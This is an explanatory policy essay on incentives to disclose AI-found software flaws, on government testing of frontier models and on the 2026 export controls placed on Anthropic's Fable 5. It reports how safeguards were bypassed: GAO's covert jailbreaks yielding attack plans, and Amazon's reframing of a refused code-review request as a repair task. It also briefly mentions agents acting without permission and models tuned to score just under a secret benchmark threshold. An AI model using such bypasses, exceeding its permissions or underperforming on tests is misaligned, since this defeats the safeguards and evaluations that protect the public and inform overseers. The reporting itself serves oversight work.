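A planned share sale makes it more expensive to disclose a flaw, because bad news just beforehand lowers the price of every share the company sells. Disclosure might cost 20 instead of 10, and silence would then be cheaper if the chance of exposure were below 50%. But American investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out something important. If the risk of a lawsuit raised the cost of exposure from 40 to 100, silence would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were below 20%. Executives who expect to sell their own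 shares and leave before any lawsuit may care less about that risk than the company should.

Developers have more reason to report flaws in other people's software, since finding them makes a developer's model look powerful. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to only about 50 organisations and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" that came with the announcement, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser. These anecdotes were useful warnings, and they also advertised the model very well. According to Tech Brew, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were soon offering their own equivalents to organisations that wanted Mythos, such as European banks.

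Outsiders can check few of these findings. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 through Project Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found that only 126, about half of one percent, had led to entries in the public CVE catalogue, which gives each published flaw a number. The others may still be real, because repairs take time and vendors don't request a CVE number for every flaw. Google's researchers say that cloud providers often fix flaws found by AI on their own servers without requesting one, according to Help Net Security. But the developer gets publicity when it announces the total, well before outsiders can check it.

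A developer can also publicise some findings while keeping others secret. If it decides who may use a model and what they may say about it, it has considerable control over which findings become news. Tech Brew quotes a letter in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent risk.

### Rivals and the Frontier Model Forum's channel

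A company that finds a jailbreak in a competitor's model can gain from publishing it, since the competitor's customers may leave. But the same jailbreak may work on its own model, and the competitor may retaliate or accuse it of acting out of self-interest. The decision is even harder when the two companies have commercial ties. Amazon, which reported a flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026, both competes with Anthropic and invests in it. Warning the competitor privately avoids many of these problems, and a company has more reason to do so if it expects the same in return.

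In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement that provides a channel for such warnings. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at cyber-attacks. The Forum had already arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

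Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn from each other only for safety and security. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists permitted uses such as improving safeguards, detecting attackers and testing models. For example, a member could train its filters on another's jailbreak. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and to keep the exchange within antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Reporting privately in this way spares a company most of the bad press and lost business that made up the loss of 10 from disclosing a flaw in the example.

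It is hard to tell how well the channel works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says members shared flaws and collections of jailbreaks and improved their models' security as a result, but does not say how many reports they made or how quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an assessment from outside the industry, described details of how the agreement is implemented and used as "unclear". Since sharing is voluntary, a member may be able to learn from others' reports while holding back its own.

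The channel also excludes most of the people a flaw might harm. Customers, independent researchers and developers outside the Forum are not party to it, though the Forum plans a trial with some of those developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments. The agreement concerns risks particular to frontier AI, so an ordinary software flaw that a model finds in a hospital's records system would normally go through coordinated disclosure instead. The channel does not replace laws that require companies to report incidents. In its NIST workshop slides, also titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum said that it is not involved in mandatory reporting.

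The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It warns in its issue brief that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or helping competitors, or if taking part triggers a legal duty to report. Meserole also asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to share, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. These points are reasonable, and the worked example supports them, since a rule that made every private warning public would give companies more reason to keep quiet. But the Forum's members also benefit if only they know about a flaw. A separate duty to report serious incidents would reduce that benefit without affecting the smaller warnings that the channel handles best.

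### Independent researchers

The security specialist Matt Johansen, interviewed for mtslive's *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, describes responsible disclosure as a kind of social contract in which vendors owe researchers credit, timely fixes and sometimes payment. Credit can be worth more than payment because a well-known discovery may lead to a job or a grant.

AI makes this bargain less attractive for flaws that many people can find. Vendors usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. If eleven people find the same flaw and each is equally likely to report it first, a $5,000 bounty is worth about $455 to each on average. Anand wondered how many other people find a flaw and keep it quiet for every ten honest researchers who report it.

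A researcher must also weigh legal risk. The vendor may close her account, or claim that her tests broke its terms of use or a law against unauthorised access, and legal protection for researchers is uneven. Suppose she expects a reward worth $5,000 and sees a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $300,000. Her expected legal cost is $6,000, which is more than the reward, so even this small risk gives her a financial reason not to report the flaw.

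A researcher who finds a flaw may be able to sell it to someone other than the vendor. By 2006, according to Anderson and Moore, the firms iDefense and Tipping Point were openly buying flaws, then telling the vendor and their own paying customers at the same time so the customers could protect themselves early. Such a firm does report flaws to the vendor, but it could make its service more valuable by leaking them to harm non-subscribers. Other buyers want to exploit the flaw, and some of them work for governments.

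### Governments and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Intelligence agencies have a reason to keep a flaw quiet, because one that nobody else knows about may let them into an adversary's computers. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* says that it is "pretty open season" for an attacker who alone knows of a flaw. But the government's own citizens often use the same software as the adversary, so leaving the flaw unreported exposes them too.

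The United States weighs these interests through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The Trump administration published an unclassified charter for it in November 2017. According to The Washington Times (2017), it did so amid concern about classified hacking tools that the government had lost and others had used in large attacks. An agency that discovers or acquires a flaw unknown to the vendor submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. A board from intelligence, military and civilian departments then considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying or law enforcement, then decides whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw for government use. Each year, agencies reconsider the flaws they have kept.

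Few figures are public. In 2016 Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated that the NSA held dozens of unreported flaws, fewer than the hundreds or thousands his audience at a hacker conference had guessed, according to Fortune (2016). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* says that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsidered from earlier years. The report does not say how many flaws the government kept, so readers cannot calculate what share it discloses. It also says that the intelligence agencies do not record how many of the disclosed flaws vendors patched, which makes it hard to judge how much the disclosures improved security.

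Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* infers that earlier reviews must have judged the ten reconsidered flaws worth keeping secret, and notes that the reason for the change is unclear. Perhaps other parties had begun to exploit them. If others have a 1% chance of finding a flaw in any given month, they have about an 11% chance of finding it within a year. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 10%, the yearly chance rises to 72%. A spy agency would then get much less value from a secret flaw, and keeping it would expose the public to far more risk.

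The process also has gaps. Dark Reading quotes a critic who objected that flaws the government obtains under non-disclosure agreements can escape review, and that such agreements are reportedly very common. Another critic, in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), pointed out that the process is "policy not law", so any administration can change it. Congress requires the government to report how many flaws it discloses each year, but that requirement doesn't cover which flaws it should disclose.

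Since July 2026 the government has also been asking companies to share flaws that AI finds through a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, whose stated purpose is to check the reports and speed up repairs. According to the law firm Steptoe, the officials who make up the clearinghouse include the director of the NSA. But the NSA also has a use for flaws that nobody repairs. Companies may be combining defensive and offensive work too. The Next Web repeats a report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic engineers inside the NSA were adapting Mythos for work that could include attacks on foreign networks.

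Taking part in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider how Gold Eagle will handle liability and confidentiality. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. A firm promise that no agency will exploit a reported flaw while the vendor is fixing it would give companies a better reason to report flaws.

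## What can government testers do that companies cannot?

Government testers can look for flaws in a model without waiting for its developer to report them, and they have no product to sell. They can compare a model's answers with classified information, try the model on the government's own networks, and test a chatbot without telling the company that runs it. But in the United States, a company can refuse to hand over an unreleased model, and the civilian centre that tests such models is small and has stopped publishing its results.

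### How a test works

That centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in the autumn of 2026), has no power to demand a model, so it negotiates an agreement with each developer. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They cover research and tests before and after a model's release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made agreements in 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who called those two partnerships "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda usually record the parties' intentions and are seldom legally binding, so a company could probably withdraw.

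The developer then gives the testers access to the model, often in a version with reduced safeguards or none. If the ordinary version refuses a request to break into a computer, testers learn that the safeguards stopped that request, but not what the model could do for someone who had jailbroken it or stolen its weights. If the version without safeguards breaks in on six tries out of ten, the public is relying on the safeguards, and the testers should find out how easily those fail. CAISI has tested safeguards too, including those of Anthropic's Fable 5. If the version without safeguards fails every time, either the model lacks the skill or the testers have not yet found a way to bring it out.

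Testers can't have a model attack a real company's computers, so they build simulated networks. The UK's institute, UK AISI, has had models attack networks like these. An exercise might have 20 steps, from finding an exposed machine to stealing a password and copying a protected file. Testers record how far the model gets on each run. If one version usually stops at step 5 and the next at step 15, the developer's models are improving quickly, even though neither version has finished the attack. But the result depends heavily on the simulated network. One with no security staff watching it is easier to attack than a bank's network, so a model that finishes the exercise might still fail against a well-defended target.

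Agents are harder to test than chatbots because a correct result can hide a bad method. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quotes Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, explaining that older tests of a flight-booking agent checked only whether it had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't read all the agent's steps could miss a huge mistake. They could also miss that an agent finished its task by entering a system without permission. UK AISI reported on unsanctioned actions of this kind in August 2026.

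Afterwards the testers tell the company what they found. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to fix anything. In return, the government learns what the models can do and how American developers compare with foreign ones. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. CAISI reported this count itself and did not list the models or any repairs that followed. The count shows that companies were cooperating, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the tests made any model safer.

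### Secrets and government networks

Companies can run most of these tests themselves, with more computing power and better knowledge of the model, but they are much less able to judge answers on classified subjects. If a model explains how to build a weapon and the decisive details are classified, the company's engineers may not know whether the explanation is right, while a government scientist with the necessary clearance can check it. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government can take part. CAISI also convenes a group of these evaluators, the TRAINS Taskforce, to give feedback on AI and national security.

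The government also controls networks that companies may not attack without its permission. In June 2026 a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive and secure government systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on the exercise, which required both parties because Anthropic had the model and the agencies had the networks. The official spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't check how serious the flaws were.

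Secrecy can make the results less useful to the company. Suppose a government scientist finds one sentence in a model's answer that would really help someone build a weapon. Identifying the sentence might reveal the secret, so the company may get only a general warning about the subject. Its engineers would then have to block far more than that sentence, including some information that legitimate scientists need. Company staff with security clearances could reduce this problem, though they might not be able to tell their colleagues why a change was necessary.

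### The covert tests of four chatbots

A company that has agreed to a test knows it is being tested. In spring 2026, however, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested four chatbots without their developers' knowledge. Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, requested the tests, and the GAO released its report on 18 November.

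According to the news site MeriTalk, GAO chose Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok using survey and web traffic data. Investigators randomly assigned two of them to a scenario in which an attacker wanted to cause mass casualties with an explosive device. The other two got a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots refused some requests, but the investigators, posing as ordinary users, got past each one's safeguards and obtained usable information from it in less than 12 hours of testing.

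GAO then consulted experts, did its own research and visited sites, and concluded that the plans were largely viable, though it did not claim that a real attack would succeed. The investigators had put the plans together using outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* lists some of the mistakes in those answers, such as inaccurate maps and a proposed date when the expected event was not taking place.

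Because the tests were covert, they also gave some idea of whether the companies noticed them. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversations, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. A test the company has agreed to in advance can measure its filters, but it is a poor way to find out whether anyone would respond to a stranger asking about bombs for hours.

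GAO, which tested one scenario per chatbot, agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not support comparisons between the chatbots. Even one success is enough to show that safeguards can fail, and GAO succeeded with all four chatbots. If investigators like these had only an even chance of getting past each chatbot's safeguards, they would still succeed with all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The results therefore suggest that determined people with some skill can usually get through, but leave the true rate very uncertain.

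Anthropic's other, more serious objection was that GAO had no baseline, so it couldn't measure "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with the chatbot than without it. An experiment on uplift would give some participants a chatbot and others only a search engine, then have experts mark their plans without knowing who had used which. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its investigation's scope. Its tests are therefore much better evidence that safeguards fail than that chatbots have made attacks more likely.

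All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports. These were their main replies:

| Company | Chatbot | Reply to GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | It adds layers of protection because any single one can fail; the tests had no baseline and did not allow comparisons |
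| Google | Gemini | It tests models before launch and forbids dangerous uses; its models have improved |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Three responses fell short of its policies, and its newer GPT-6 Astra refused the same prompts |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok | GAO used paid American accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones |

OpenAI's reply included the most evidence. The company said it had given GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and that the model generally refused more of them or gave safer alternatives. GAO's report contains no independent check of this test. Replaying old prompts is also a fairly easy test for a new model to pass. An investigator who was refused would have reworded the request, and a replay can't show whether that would have worked.

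A company that received more than 300 of GAO's prompts made a similar argument, pointing out that the model had given harmless answers to a third of them, refused another third, and responded to others by suggesting something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of technology and cybersecurity, replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted. He is right that the refusal rate matters less than whether an attacker who keeps trying eventually gets through.

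GAO had a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to release the work at all, Walsh said, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. It published its findings but withheld the prompts, which protects the public from copycats. It also did not say which chatbot had produced which plan, so customers can't put pressure on a particular company. The developers did not get everything they wanted either. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes an October letter in which Anthropic asked for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. In coordinated disclosure of an ordinary software flaw, the vendor would normally get such details at the start.

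### Early access under Executive Order 14409

GAO can test only what the public can already use. To find dangers before release, the government needs companies to cooperate, and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 made that cooperation more urgent. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, in Tom's Hardware, describes reports that an early draft of the order would have made government review mandatory. A later draft asked for 90 days' access.

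The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is much milder. Section 3 requires agencies to create a classified benchmark for the hacking skills of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The section also rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

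The 30 days therefore come before the first outside release, which may be well before the public gets the model. If a company plans to give the model to banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could start testing on 1 September. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the cut from 90 days a "game changer" because companies could do other preparations at the same time. He also said the framework should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026).

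A month may be enough to measure a dangerous skill, but it leaves little time to respond. If testers find a serious problem on day 25, the company has five days to fix it before the planned release, and the order does not require a delay if the problem remains. Earlier access would help, but an unfinished model may behave differently from the one customers get.

A good reason to keep the benchmark secret is that a company that knows the questions can train its model to refuse them, or to score just under the threshold, without making the model any safer. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible, and even a developer has to ask which side of it a model falls on. The order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much each of them learns.

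Some critics also fear that the government could use early access against companies it dislikes. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of "potential weaponization" against any company in conflict with the administration. He had some reason to worry, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before the company announced Mythos. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company had sued. Even a voluntary scheme can put pressure on a company if the officials who run it also help to choose the model's first users.

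### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and many people expected to see the framework. The official said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

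What outsiders know about the Trump administration's AI framework comes mostly from people who attended or heard about White House meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. While the government reviewed a model, the company would keep it in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, which matters to UK AISI because its work depends on access before release.

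The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This omission is strange because testing before release is most useful for models that nobody can withdraw later. It would matter less if the best open models stayed well behind the best closed ones, but then a threshold based on ability would exclude them anyway.

Even the companies taking part had trouble learning the rules. Officials presented the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so they had to rely on memory. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) adds that in September companies were still unsure how to begin a review, who would have access to their models and which models the framework covered. The framework also had no process for telling the public about incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the break-in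 at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is no clear public evidence that any named model has gone through it. OpenAI's Astra looks like an obvious candidate, as the first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. But the threshold for review is also classified, so outsiders can't tell which models should have been reviewed or whether they were. In August, the Cato Institute (2026) complained about a "black-boxed" process that would hide the criteria, the companies and the reasoning behind each decision. This is an unusual objection to a voluntary scheme from a think tank that generally opposes regulation. It seems fair, because the government could publish the procedure and still keep the questions secret.

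### Money, staff and independence

CAISI has $10 million a year for the staff and computers it needs to test models from some of the world's richest companies. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job after four days in spring 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

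The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. By August OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A respected government tester can reassure customers, and a voluntary one is less restrictive for companies than a regulator.

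In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become more closely involved, and that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Closer ties to the White House could make CAISI more effective. The centre can't order a company to repair a model or delay its release, so its findings have little effect unless someone powerful acts on them. If its staff found that a new model could shut down a power grid, the company would probably act faster on a call from the president's chief of staff than on a letter from a standards institute. Some supporters also think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its position does need strengthening, since the June order gave the NSA the decision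 on covered models and made the Commerce Department one of several parties to consult.

The White House also wants American companies to build faster than their Chinese rivals. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", Hindustan Times reports in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Testers who depend on his staff for money and influence may soften an inconvenient finding without being asked. They might also be pressed to treat a company harshly if it has quarrelled with the administration, as Anthropic has. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the industry.

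There is no proof that this has happened. The centre had stopped publishing by August, apparently before the request to report to the White House, and losing two directors in a few months could disrupt any small office. But publication would be the best protection against interference, because outsiders could compare the centre's conclusions with its evidence. GAO published findings on a very dangerous subject while keeping its prompts secret. It also answers to Congress, so the White House has much less control over what it says. However, GAO lacks CAISI's access to unreleased models.

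The White House has since taken a larger role in dealing with AI companies. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the federal government's work on AI and reports to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that CISA, which has the closest ties to hospitals, utilities and other likely victims, was absent. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks that choosing Clayton and the Pentagon official favours secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The trade commission chairman's presence counts somewhat against this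 view, since his agency protects consumers.

The force has begun by overseeing companies' promises to police themselves. In September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report from December, says company representatives had met officials to discuss the next steps. The companies promised to set up internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are keeping to the accord. Logan Koepke of the technology non-profit Upturn asked what role this leaves for government testing. Auditors could do much of the routine work, but few are likely to have access to classified information, and the companies that hire them can limit what they see or dismiss them.

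## What happened when Amazon found a flaw in Anthropic's model?

CAISI cannot order a company to withdraw a model, but in June 2026 the US government used export controls to force one off the market. The Commerce Department imposed them on Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it, because of a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found. Anthropic shut the model down for everyone for more than two weeks. The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and almost nobody else had read Amazon's report.

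### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet. These safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block those that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin.

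Anthropic knew that the safeguards could fail. It had reported that UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. But the company said that 1,000 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the government had known about the planned release and had not objected.

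Amazon was an unlikely company to cause Anthropic trouble, since it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service and was among the first companies to get Mythos through Glasswing. *The week that changed AI*, a Fortune article (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), gives the fullest account of how Amazon's findings reached officials. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, already had a call scheduled with White House officials for Thursday 11 June on an unrelated topic. He mentioned the jailbreak, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

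This account relies on two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, and other reports complicate it. Axios reports that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but does not name them. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was responding to a customer and regulator more than volunteering a complaint about a company it partly owns. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security and that it does not share the details. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon also notified Anthropic promptly.

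The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1pm, cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. At 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get the government's approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

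Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all users. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) recorded that his access failed at 9:59pm.

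Testing under Executive Order 14409 was voluntary, but one person familiar with the matter told Axios that the export controls amounted to a licensing regime. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, thought the controls were on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed export law for models that people use over the internet.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, which came back first even though it had fewer safeguards.

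### What Amazon's report showed

The most detailed public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, created Microsoft's first bug bounty and helped write the international standards for disclosing flaws. Anthropic gave her a copy of the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

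According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. They then turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to find a program's weaknesses.

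Moussouris denied that this was a jailbreak. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she considered this the most valuable thing a model could do for them. Anthropic's account is slightly less reassuring, because it includes one case in which Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts may be compatible, since a common way to test a fix is to try the attack and check that it no longer works. The same code would work against a computer without the fix.

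The government's wider concern was that if Amazon could get past Fable 5's filters in days, a foreign adversary could too. Anthropic itself had judged Mythos too dangerous for the public, and Fable 5 was the same kind of model behind filters. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness".

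Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. Besides its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 that the government had approved. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the decision. But if the Post is right, Amazon's report gave officials a reason to impose export controls that some of them already wanted.

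### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and said that many less capable ones could identify them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight of the other models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is right, the controls stopped defenders from using Fable 5 but left attackers with several substitutes.

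These tests address only part of the government's concern. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. A weaker model also succeeded on those flaws, so the report did not demonstrate any special danger, but this doesn't show what the same technique would have produced on harder code. Testing that would require programs with obscure flaws that Mythos can find and weaker models can't. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Moussouris's article describes such a test. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, which is true of the results in the report and may well be true in general.

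Outsiders gave Anthropic considerable support, but little of it was based on tests. Moussouris read the report but does not say that she repeated its tests. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that about 100 security professionals, some of them at Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter arguing that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They knew from their own work what other models could do. But Moussouris wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so the other signatories were judging the decision without seeing the main evidence for it.

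Kahn repeats an unnamed source's claim that White House officials saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have helped bring on the controls. She spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work, which gives her a professional stake in the subject but also makes her unusually well qualified to judge this case.

CAISI was best placed to settle the matter. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". But this is Anthropic's summary, and a general verdict on the safeguards does not show how much harm Amazon's technique could have done. Still, it suggests that the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that its Commerce Department had treated as a national security risk.

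*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a later test in which FAR.AI, a non-profit, tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as hacking or biological weapons. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had even a 0.2% chance of success, 1,500 independent attempts would have found at least one jailbreak about 95% of the time. The results are good evidence that Fable 5 resists well-known methods better than some rivals do. But FAR.AI published them on 29 July, after Anthropic had changed the filters, and did not try Amazon's technique.

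### The new filter and its price

Although Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, it trained a new classifier to stop it. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and the remaining answers may contain information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to the older Opus 4.8.

The figure is Anthropic's own and applies to the technique in Amazon's report, so a differently worded request might be more likely to get past the filter. The filter also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more in its announcement, but even a low rate would affect many people. Suppose programmers send a million requests in a day, and 100 of them are attempts to misuse the technique. The filter would stop about 99 of those attempts. If it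 also refused an extra 1% of the harmless requests, it would turn away about 10,000 of them, or roughly 100 for every attempt at misuse.

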